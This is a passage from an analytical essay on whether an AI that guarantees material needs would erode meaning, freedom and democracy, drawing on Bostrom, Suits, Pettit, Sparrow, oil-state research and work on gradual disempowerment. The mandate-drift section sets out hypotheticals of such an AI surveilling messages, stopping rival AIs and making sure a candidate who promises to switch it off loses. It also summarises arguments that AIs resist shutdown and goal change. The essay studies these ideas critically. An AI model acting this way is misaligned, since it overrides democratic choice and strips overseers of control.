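Comparisons between countries raise a different worry, that material comfort might itself weaken people's sense of meaning. In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener used a 2007 Gallup poll of more than 140,000 people in 132 countries, which included the question "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" They found that people in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but that people in poor countries were more likely to find their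 lives meaningful.

Religion partly explained why people in poorer countries found more meaning in life. They were more religious, and religion still mattered after Oishi and Diener allowed for education, birth rates and individualism. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, the two researchers think religion connects daily hardship to a larger whole. Rich countries also had higher suicide rates.

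Within a country, people who find life meaningful tend to be more satisfied with it. Across nations, however, the correlation between meaning and satisfaction is -0.33, according to *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of studies on the two. The review suggests this is because people turn to religion to cope with misery, so miserable countries are more religious even though their most religious citizens are the happiest there. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) makes a related argument about individuals. People with money can buy pleasant experiences and pay others to do their chores, while people without it have to rely more on sources of happiness that cost little, such as a sense of purpose in life.

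If that is right, an AI could weaken religion by removing hardships that religion helps people bear, even if its mandate left faith entirely to believers.

But the evidence for such a chain of events is thin. According to *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Oishi and Diener's study was still the only large cross-cultural one on meaning in life as of 2022. It relied on one question, asked in one year, and a comparison between Togo and Denmark can't show what happens to the Togolese as they grow richer. Oishi and Diener themselves hoped to follow countries over time.

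The newer survey by VanderWeele and colleagues had mixed results. When they left out the questions about money, Nigeria and Kenya scored about 7.8 for flourishing, compared with 7.0 in Sweden, 6.9 in the United Kingdom and 5.9 in Japan, the lowest score. But Israel, a rich country, scored 8.0, and Turkey, which is poorer than Japan or Britain, came second from last. These scores combine meaning with health, happiness and other things, and people in different cultures may use a ten-point scale differently. Americans who had grown up in families short of money reported somewhat more meaning as adults, which is some support for the idea that hardship can contribute to a sense of purpose.

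Religion mattered in this survey as well. People who attended services more than once a week averaged 7.67, compared with 6.86 for those who never went. The difference ranged from 2.33 points in Hong Kong to 0.15 in India. Berkessel, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *National religiosity eases the psychological burden of poverty*, found that being poor harms people's wellbeing less in more religious countries. So part of the apparent effect of wealth is probably an effect of living in a more secular society, and some societies have become rich without becoming very secular. The German cash trial is better evidence about the effect of money itself, and the money increased people's sense of purpose.

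### When an AI could do everything better

All these people lived in a world that still needed human effort. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what would be left to do in a world that didn't. In the first of two stages he describes, machines do all the paid work, and people live like retirees or aristocrats, with time for hobbies, children and study. In the second, machines make much of the leisure pointless too. A man who jogs to stay fit could take a pill that does the same for his heart and his mood. A woman who enjoys choosing furniture could let an AI choose it, and she would like the result better. Parents who read to their children would know that a machine could read more patiently and choose better books.

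What Bostrom calls deep redundancy affects any activity that people do to get something else, once there is an easier way to get it. Jahoda's unemployed men could at least have gone to the library and learned something useful. Under deep redundancy, even learning would have an easier substitute.

He doesn't conclude that such a life would be bad. People could still feel great pleasure and have rich experiences of beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves goals that only their own effort can achieve. They would also remain involved with one another through traditions, promises and other people's wishes. For example, if a woman's grandfather asked her to sing at his funeral, a better singer could not do it for her.

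The idea of setting oneself a goal comes largely from Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but refuses to carry it there. A game needs a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, rules that forbid the most efficient way of reaching it, and a player who accepts the rules because they make the game possible. Suits imagined a utopia in which people had everything they wanted, including all scientific knowledge. A man there who built a house himself would be playing a game, because he could have had the house without building it. Suits thought that playing games was the only thing left worth doing there, and so the ideal of existence.

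Suits also saw why this was troubling. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines people in utopia discovering that their carpentry and science are only games and deciding that such lives are hardly worth living.

Philosophers disagree about whether they would be right. Thomas Hurka, in "Games and the Good" (2006), argued that doing something difficult is valuable in itself, so a hard climb or a well-played chess game would be a real achievement. People have kept playing chess even though computers have been better at it than any human since the late 1990s. Susan Wolf set a stricter standard in "Happiness and Meaning" (1997), arguing that a meaningful life requires active engagement in projects of worth. She did not think crossword puzzles qualified, however absorbing. On her view, people in Suits's utopia could be happy and busy without having much meaning in their lives.

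The comparison with chess has limits, because nobody ever needed the result of a chess game, so a stronger computer took nothing away from it. A doctor who has spent thirty years saving lives would lose more if a machine did it better, because she cared about the patients as well as about practising medicine well.

### Would it help if the AI held back?

Limiting AI to material needs seems to leave people with work that is more than a game. If the AI refuses to write constitutions, settle quarrels or run schools, people have to do it, and the results depend on them. If a teacher planned a poor lesson, for example, the class would learn less.

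For some activities, the AI's restraint makes little difference. The granddaughter's song keeps its value even if a machine could sing it better, and a climber's route is still worth climbing even if a helicopter could reach the summit.

An AI that holds back to leave people meaningful work can harm others who need the result. Suppose that negotiators spend two years ending a civil war that an AI could have settled in a week. Their work has a purpose only because the AI held back, and thousands of people may have died in the meantime. We would be horrified if a mountain rescue team left its helicopter in the hangar to make the rescue more meaningful. Suits's definition explains why, since players must accept a game's obstacles voluntarily, as a climber does, and the injured man waiting for rescue did not.

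Whether work would feel less meaningful to people who know an AI could do it probably depends on why the AI holds back. If it leaves tasks undone so that people have something to do, they may feel like children given chores to keep them busy. *The Solved World* raises this concern when it calls such areas enclosures. But people also keep some decisions for themselves because they think those decisions are theirs to make. Jurors don't usually find their work pointless, even though a panel of retired judges might reach better verdicts. People in a town that runs its own schools may feel the same, especially if they chose the limit on AI and could change it.

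That defence works better for politics than for most of people's daily activities. An AI with a mandate for basic provision would grow food, build houses and treat the sick, which are among the jobs where people can most easily see that others need them. It would leave people art, religion and government, which occupy few of them full-time. The Rohingya men seem to have gained from earning something for their families, but their families wouldn't need a breadwinner if an AI already fed them. If the aim is to protect meaning, then, giving material needs to AI and everything else to humans may be close to the wrong way round.

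An AI could leave some material work to people who wanted it, much as the Austrian employment service created jobs to suit its participants. Those participants felt more respected even though they knew that the state had set up the programme for their benefit. The refugees also valued a job that aid workers had designed for a study, though they had been told that their counts would help organisations provide better services. Neither group had reason to think that a machine could do the same work instantly and for free. Researchers could test how much that matters by giving two groups the same paid job and telling only one group that a machine could do it.

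## Can people stay free if an AI provides for them?

People with secure food and plenty to do may still lack control over their lives. An AI's help can determine how someone's life turns out before she acts, and a provider has some power over anyone who needs it. A whole country can face a similar problem, because a government funded by income from machines has less reason to listen to its citizens.

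### A gift of $250

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can forecast what a person will earn. Suppose it predicts that a woman will make $999,750 without help, and its goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000. It gives her $250 and leaves, and she earns the rest as she would have anyway.

The AI gave her only $250 because it predicted that she would earn the other $999,750. If it had predicted that she would earn nothing, it would have given her the full $1,000,000. She therefore ends up with the same amount however much she works, even though her bank statements suggest that she made 99.975% of it herself.

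Now suppose the AI gives her $1,000,000 regardless of what it expects her to do. She still earns $999,750 and ends up with $1,999,750. This AI has given her 4,000 times as much, yet Yudkowsky suggests that it has constrained her less, because every dollar she earned left her a dollar richer. The table applies both policies to people who earn different amounts.

| Earned by own effort | Top-up from the AI | Total with top-up | Flat grant from the AI | Total with flat grant |
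|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,200,000 |

The top-up works like a 100% tax on the first million dollars anyone earns. With the flat grant, effort makes the same difference as it would without AI.

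One objection is that the woman's income does depend on her work, because the AI leaves after handing over the $250, and if she then stopped working she would have only that. Yudkowsky's answer draws on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second, smaller prize alone. If the AI forecasts well enough, it would have given a woman who was going to stop working a million dollars, not $250. This answer is less convincing if the forecasts are poor, but a benefits office can produce the same result without forecasting, by checking what people earned last month and making up the difference.

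What looks like a flat grant could also be a top-up. The AI might have given the woman $1,000,000 because it wanted her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. Yudkowsky accepts that her freedom would then depend on how the AI reached its decision, which she can't observe. A commenter on the essay proposes the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. A published rule that pays everyone the same amount passes that test, because nobody could have chosen the amount with her in mind.

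The drawback of flat grants is their cost. Suppose a society guarantees everyone $20,000 a year and a man earns $12,000. Topping up his income costs $8,000, but he would have the same $20,000 if he didn't work. A flat grant costs $20,000 and leaves him with $32,000. Many governments compromise by withdrawing part of a benefit as earnings rise. If he lost 50 cents of the grant for each dollar he earned, he would receive $14,000 and have $26,000 in all. A government that pays for flat grants by taxing wages also takes back some of what people earn, but one that could tax machines instead would not have to.

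Some targeted help doesn't weaken the link between effort and income. A supplement for someone who uses a wheelchair doesn't shrink when she gets a promotion, and few people would injure themselves to get free treatment. An AI should therefore adjust its help to circumstances that people can't easily change, not to how hard they try. The risk also grows with the number of areas of life the AI covers. Topping up everyone's food settles only whether they eat, but an AI that did the same for happiness, friendships and careers could leave people very little to decide.

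### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described a related problem in "The Samaritan's Dilemma" (1975). A Samaritan wants to help a poor man and would like him to work, but the man would rather have the help without working. The numbers below are illustrative, with the Samaritan's payoff first and the man's second.

| | The man works | The man doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| The Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
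| The Samaritan doesn't help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the man does, because helping gets him 4 instead of 2 if the man works and 3 instead of 1 if he doesn't. The man knows this, so he doesn't work, and the Samaritan gets 3 instead of 4. The Samaritan could do better by threatening to help only if the man works, because the man would then get 3 for working and 1 for not working. But the threat works only if the man believes it, and a kind Samaritan will be tempted to give in. Buchanan suggested handing the decision to an agent with strict instructions.

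An AI could be such an agent, but a mandate to guarantee food would forbid it from carrying out the threat. It might instead pretend that no help was coming and then rescue people anyway. *Free to Optimize* notes that this bluff didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank. It rejects the bluff for an AI because people don't want to be fooled about their own lives.

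A flat grant avoids part of the dilemma, because the man can't get more help by doing less. He may still work less, since he needs the wages less. The income trials suggest that modest payments reduce work only modestly, but Finland's trial suggests that flat payments do little to encourage it. The better argument for flat grants is therefore that people's choices still have real consequences, whether or not anyone works more.

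The dilemma may also matter less with an AI than with a human giver, because an AI that ran the farms wouldn't need the man to support himself. His idleness would be a problem only if it was bad for him or for the people around him.

### Even a kind master

A flat grant limits what the AI does, but the AI could still stop paying it. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, that possibility alone can make people unfree. Pettit revived republicanism, an old tradition in which freedom means having no master. On the more familiar view, known as negative liberty, a slave is free as long as his owner doesn't interfere with him, but a republican would consider him unfree because the owner could interfere at any time.

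Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another party could make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A government interferes with everyone when it sets taxes and speed limits, but it need not dominate anyone if citizens can challenge these rules and make it change them. Pettit also offers an "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

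Sparrow (2023) applies this to superintelligence in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Researchers have mostly responded by trying to ensure that the computers would be kind. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind. A superintelligence could interfere in nearly any human choice, and the researchers who worry about it generally assume that nobody could stop it, so people would do as they liked only because it let them.

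Sparrow argues that people wouldn't be free even if the AI asked them what they wanted and carried it out, as civil servants do for a parliament. A parliament's power is compatible with freedom partly because citizens can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow argues that people would still be dominated even if the builders could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone, because it could harm them if it wanted to, but admits that this case strains ordinary ideas of freedom. In Sparrow's view, people would be free only if the AI were unable to want to harm them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and warns that making its motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent. Sparrow concludes that fear for human freedom gives us a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

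Critics of republicanism think its standard for freedom is too strict. Thomas Simpson, in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017), objects that any large enough group of citizens could overpower the rest if it chose to, so nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Other philosophers, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, hold that people's freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether it is possible. On their view, people could be very free under an AI that was almost certain to leave them alone.

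The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because both sides assume that people know how the AI will behave. If people can't be sure that it will stay kind, they have reason to flatter it and to avoid plans that might displease it, which makes them less free on either view.

### Does a limited mandate help?

Limiting an AI to meeting material needs restricts its purposes but might not reduce its power. Controlling what people need to live also confers especially great power. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". Unlike an AI that only gave advice, an AI that supplied food could influence an election it had no authority over by delivering late to a city that had voted the wrong way.

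Limiting an AI to material needs does make it easier to recognise when the AI is restricting people's freedom. If it may only supply food, housing and medicine, any condition it attaches to them is an obvious breach. An AI with a broad mandate could, for example, tie a woman's housing to her attendance at therapy and present this as concern for her wellbeing. People can object more easily to a breach they recognise, though they may still be unable to stop it.

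*Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (Bryson, 2025) warns that if the humans in charge of a basic income decided they couldn't afford to keep everyone alive, they could "just cut off the spigot". Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, thinks people are more secure when others need their skills or custom, and that paying them to stay outside the economy makes them expendable in the eyes of tyrants. Bryson also suspects that some technologists favour a basic income because they think most people's efforts are worth little, but the argument doesn't depend on this guess. Bryson would rather raise minimum wages and enforce decent working conditions.

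However, a job can also put people under someone else's power. A worker who can't afford to lose her wages has to put up with a lot from her boss, and a wife with no income may have to put up with worse from her husband. Pettit himself defended a basic income for this reason in "A Republican Right to Basic Income?" (2007). The fall in violence by partners in the Ecuadorian aid experiment fits his argument. A guaranteed income can therefore free people from the power of individual bosses and husbands while making them all dependent on one large provider. That is a good trade if they can control the provider, as citizens of a working democracy partly can.

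### What oil has done to governments

Political scientists have studied a similar question in countries that depend on oil income. A rentier state gets much of its income from rents, such as payments for oil, rather than from taxes. Its rulers can keep taxes low, buy support with jobs and subsidies, and pay for a large security force. Citizens who pay little tax may also demand less say in how the government spends its money.

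*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) examined data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It found that states that depended more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, after allowing for income, religion and some other differences. A state as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. The model also predicts a larger loss in poorer countries. An oil discovery that added $10 billion a year in exports would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per head had been $800, but by only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

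Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. Ross points out that farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, and that most of the money goes to private producers rather than the state. This is the most important comparison for AI, because AI could produce enormous wealth while employing hardly anyone.

The tax explanation is less certain than the pattern. States that relied more on ordinary taxes were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so taxes seem to account for only part of that effect. Ross also quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the region had ever led people to demand democracy.

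A bigger problem is that oil states may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Weak institutions might keep a country from developing other industries, which makes it look dependent on oil, and also keep it from becoming democratic. One way to address this is to compare each country only with itself at other times. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he acknowledges in a footnote.

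Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their challenge on that kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled records from as early as 1800 and found no sign that resource wealth had kept countries from becoming democratic. Most of the 53 resource-dependent states they followed became more democratic.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries, so rulers had little of it to spend. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross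 also point out that the progress of the 53 states means little without a control group, and that states without oil had progressed much more.

Later work mostly supports a narrower claim, that oil helps autocrats stay in power. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark examined 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 and found that autocracies which depended more on resources were less likely to become democratic. They note that the theory doesn't imply existing democracies will fall. *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (2024) estimates that a large oil or gas discovery reduces an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30% to 50%. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, in which giant oil discoveries protected leaders only where democracy was weak.

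Researchers still disagree about whether there is a political resource curse. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find large differences between regions and substantial evidence that there is no such curse. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, consider the question unresolved because the rents have been poorly measured. Masi and Ricciuti describe the evidence for established democracies as ambiguous, with some studies finding that oil makes them more stable.

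### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to weaken governments' incentive to invest in their citizens, as oil wealth does, but more strongly. States now build schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI did the work, that spending would bring the state no return. Drago and Laine grant the common objection that parents may still want human teachers, but argue that nobody with money will have an incentive to fund the schools.

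They give two reasons why AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to invest in other industries and their workers. And an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, whom AI and robots could replace.

But oil states have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a head each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat had ruled each since then. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt.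 If that is right, AI is dangerous mainly because surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove the threat of revolt.

Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen, and the country remains a democracy. But it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine think few countries could copy it, and that good institutions won't be enough if all the incentives work against them.

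*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond rulers. It suggests that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, pay for work has been about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can decline to apply a cruel rule. If AI took over these roles one by one, people could lose their influence without any AI trying to seize power.

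Each loss would also make the others harder to resist. For example, voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend money to change the law and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. In a relative loss, the milder case, people live well on investments or a basic income while the economy increasingly serves other ends. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more art than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. In an absolute loss, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities.

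An AI that guaranteed everyone's material needs would prevent the worse case while the guarantee held, but not the milder one. If it also left government to people, then police, judges and officials would still be human and could refuse orders, which is an advantage over the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe. That advantage would last only if the limit covered every powerful AI, because a government could otherwise buy a different system to run its police.

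*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the idea of gradual disempowerment and points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption may not hold, because a society with failing institutions might have trouble building data centres and power stations.

Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. But today's workers expect to retire, so they also have reason to keep pensions generous. Nobody has tested whether votes alone would protect people if almost everyone lived on public money.

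Abundance might also reduce how much goodwill people need from a ruler. If AI made an economy a hundred times larger, feeding everyone might take only a tiny share of it. Drago and Laine respond that greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit, and that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind one that didn't. They may be right about countries close to war, but Norway has taxed oil without ruining its economy.

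The warnings about rulers are also in tension with Sparrow's. People depend on a government's goodwill if it can switch the AI off. An AI that no government could switch off would feed people even if their rulers objected, as long as it kept to its mandate, but people would then depend on the AI.

### How to make people harder to cut off

If people had a legal right to support, they would be owed it rather than given it as a favor. Hamilton made his remark about subsistence while defending the US Constitution's ban on Congress cutting the pay of sitting judges. Judges still depend on the government for their pay, but it can't punish them for a ruling by paying them less. A fixed level of support could protect everyone in the same way. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court gave welfare recipients some of this protection by ruling that officials must give them a hearing before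 ending their payments. The hearing gives recipients something close to the power to contest decisions, which Pettit thinks freedom requires.

But lawmakers can change a law. Congress ended the main federal entitlement to cash support for poor families in 1996, and a governor of Alaska cut the state's oil dividend with a veto. A constitutional right is harder to remove, though it still depends on officials obeying the courts. A court order against a superintelligence would work only if the AI chose to obey it.

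Citizens could instead own shares in the companies that own the machines. They would then have a right to dividends and a vote on how the companies were run. But poor people might sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply, which helped a small group gain control of valuable businesses. A ban on selling or a common fund like Norway's would prevent that, but would give politicians more say over the money. Citizens would also need someone to enforce their ownership rights. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could keep receiving income from capital while losing any real part in economic decisions.

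With many providers, someone whose food stopped coming from one could go to another. How well this protects people depends on how separate the providers are. Ten companies that run copies of the same AI could all fail, or all refuse a customer, on the same day, and a government could order all ten to stop serving its critics. Drago and Laine would spread AI more widely still, so that ordinary people control their own systems, much as personal computers let people use computing without relying on large organisations. They accept that this would also give dangerous people more power, so they want much stronger defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks first. Sparrow's objection would remain if any one system became powerful enough to overrule the rest.

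People could also keep the ability to feed themselves and treat their own sick. Switzerland already requires importers to hold roughly three to four months' reserves of staple foods. Once those run out, a country needs fertiliser plants, and farmers and doctors who have practised recently. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for a job as soon as they think a machine will take it, so keeping these skills would take deliberate effort. A country might pay a small part of its population to farm and run clinics by older methods, as it now pays for an army it hopes not to use. Some of them might be glad to do work that others could one day need.

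Such a reserve would be most useful if the AI broke down, or if its owners tried to use food as a threat. It would also let people refuse the AI's help without starving. It would do little against a hostile superintelligence, because anything able to run the world's farms could probably also stop people from running their own.

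## Would a limited mandate grow?

An AI that began by supplying food, shelter, energy and medical care could end up doing much more. It might take on new tasks because they help with the old ones, or people might give it more to do. Many human institutions have expanded beyond their original purposes in this way, a process called mandate drift, though some have kept to a narrow job for more than a century.

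### From groceries to elections

Suppose the mandate is a single sentence: make sure that everyone always has food, shelter, energy and medicine. A literal-minded AI might reason from it like this:

1. Food and medicine travel by sea, rail and road, so the AI must protect ports and railways.
2. Wars close ports and destroy crops, so it must prevent wars.
3. A few saboteurs could poison a reservoir or shut down a power grid, so it must watch for anyone planning to.
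4. A rival AI could seize the farms or the power stations, so it must stop anyone from building one strong enough.
5. A candidate for president promises to switch the AI off, so it must make sure that she loses.

Nobody has added a purpose to the mandate, and the early steps are reasonable, since wars do cause famines. But by the fourth step the provider has taken on much of the night watchman's job, and by the fifth it is deciding elections, which the mandate was meant to leave to people.

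A mandate to meet material needs could grow largely because those needs must always be met. Suppose a country's food supply has a two-in-a-million chance of failing next year, and reading everybody's messages would reduce that to one in a million. An AI told to make the supply as safe as possible would read the messages, unless it also cared about privacy.

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called a similar idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that agents with very different final goals, which they pursue for their own sake, will probably share some instrumental goals, which are means to those ends. For example,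 an AI that delivers food and one that makes paperclips would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither could do its task while off.

A modest final goal doesn't remove these reasons. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, to plan better and to build stronger defences around the planet. Each addition would help less than the last, but it would also be easier to get, so the expansion might never stop. An AI that cared only about feeding people on Earth would have similar reasons to expand.

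Bostrom also expects agents to protect their final goals from change, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal. The AI's reasoning would therefore tend to expand its activities while leaving its purpose the same. It would also give the AI a reason to resist anyone who wanted to lengthen or shorten the list of needs.

Bostrom acknowledges that the argument has limits. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to expand easily, or for one with equally powerful rivals.

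### Is "enough" a safe goal?

Designing the AI to stop once people have enough may not keep its mandate limited, as Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches its target, while a maximiser always looks for the best plan. On average, a maximiser with the same goal does at least as well. For a satisficer that can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximiser may therefore be the easiest way to reach its target.

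A commenter illustrated this with a game show. Sally is content with any choice that gives her an average of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss her average is (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and get ten, making her average (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9, so she reaches her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

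Sally would have no reason to change if she could already reach her target. Other commenters objected to how Armstrong defined that target. Armstrong's agent tries to make E[*N*] reach nine, where *N* is the number of paperclips and E is the average over all possible outcomes. It would accept a tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips, since the average would still be high enough. An agent that maximises E[min(*N*, 9)] gets no credit for a tenth paperclip, so it would reject that gamble and make nine.

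The second goal suits a food guarantee better, because a huge surplus in one year doesn't make up for a famine in another. But Armstrong replied that an agent with this kind of goal is already a maximiser, and may obsessively count its paperclips. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. It could keep acquiring resources to recheck its work, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. An AI with a capped goal would therefore still have a reason to keep making more certain that people have enough grain, even though it would have no reason to grow more than they can eat.

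*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses satisficers mathematically. In one example, a satisficer faces three outcomes, two in one group and one in another. The outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the agent picks at random among those worth at least 3. It always picks from the pair when the single outcome is worth 0 and does so half the time otherwise, which averages two-thirds across the six possible ways to assign the values. A maximiser, which always picks the outcome worth 10, would also pick from the pair two-thirds of the time. Aiming for "enough" therefore doesn't reduce the tendency to choose the side with more options.

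However, an agent that chose blindly would also pick from the pair two-thirds of the time, because the pair contains two of the three outcomes. The example describes goals assigned at random, whereas the builders of an AI provider would choose its goal carefully.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that an AI would cause a catastrophe just because power is useful for its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Anyone predicting catastrophe must show that an AI would want power enough to disempower humanity for it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which was by then far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

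An AI with that much understanding would probably see that people who asked for food had not asked it to rig an election. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real power. Thorstad's argument is also about catastrophe, and a mandate can grow a great deal without causing one. A conscientious human official might watch for saboteurs.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the claim that AI will seek power by default. The paper proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it unless we know what it wants, so the claim often predicts little. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and an AI able to run the world's farms, power grids and hospitals might well have that chance.

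### When people ask for more

An AI's duties could also grow because people ask it to do more. If it already heats the school and the maths teacher resigns, parents may well ask it to teach the class.

Public spending gives a long record of what people have wanted from their governments. In the late nineteenth century the German economist Adolph Wagner predicted that the state's share of the economy would rise as countries industrialised and grew richer, a prediction now known as Wagner's law. Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht, in *Public Spending in the 20th Century* (2000), found that average government spending in a group of industrial countries rose from about 11% of the economy around 1870 to about 45% in 1996. Much of the increase paid for things governments had hardly done before. Spending on subsidies and transfers, which include pensions, rose from about 1% of the economy to more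 than 20%.

The evidence that higher incomes caused governments to grow is mixed. Rati Ram (1987) examined 115 countries and found that government often grew as a country became richer, but that richer countries did not generally have larger governments than poorer ones at the same date. Dick Durevall and Magnus Henrekson (2011) studied Sweden and Britain since the start of industrialisation and found clear support for Wagner's law only between about 1860 and the mid-1970s. Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, yet its government usually spends less than a fifth of national income. Voting rights, ageing populations and political ideas also seem to matter.

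The slower growth since the 1970s may be a poor guide to whether demands on an AI would level off, because taxpayers pay for new public programmes and so have a reason to resist them. If machines covered the cost, voters could ask for another service without giving up anything they would notice. But the same abundance might also let people buy what they wanted elsewhere, and then the provider's mandate would not have to grow.

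### One job leads to another

Providers that do one job well are often given others. Britain's Post Office had counters all over the country, so in 1861 the government used them to open a savings bank. The Post Office took over the telegraphs in 1870, began paying old-age pensions in 1909, and ran nearly all of Britain's telephones from 1912. Each addition made sense because the Post Office already had the buildings and clerks. The government later reversed part of this growth, separating the telephone business in 1981 and selling just over half of it in 1984.

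One task can also reveal a need for another. In *Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) describe how international bodies that set out to train police found that a professional police force needs courts and prisons. Courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law. The plan to train police grew into a plan to remake much of a country's legal system. Similarly, an AI that provides a man with insulin might find that he is too depressed to take it, that he is depressed because his marriage is failing, and that his marriage is failing because he drinks.

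Barnett and Finnemore also show how a mandate can expand when a word in it changes meaning. "Security" once meant protection from invading armies. During the struggle against apartheid in South Africa, the UN Security Council began to treat human rights abuses as threats to security, which gave the UN grounds to act on them. Many people would welcome that change, and it happened without amending the UN's charter. The meanings of "medicine" and "shelter" could expand in the same way, especially since people tend to think they need more as they grow wealthier.

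Staff don't always want their organisation to grow. Barnett and Finnemore note that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed expanding those bodies in the 1990s. An AI might also advise against extending its mandate, and people might trust its advice because it had nothing to gain.

But asking the AI whether to extend its mandate would already give it political influence. *The Solved World* points out that an AI able to transform medicine and logistics would probably predict the effects of any limit on it better than the people who set that limit. Each time a legislature reviewed the mandate, the AI could show how many lives an extension would save. The AI might be right every time, and a legislature that refused would have to explain why it was letting those people die.

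### Powers that outlast an emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew through a ratchet. Wars and depressions led people to accept new federal powers, and when each crisis ended, the government gave up only some of them.

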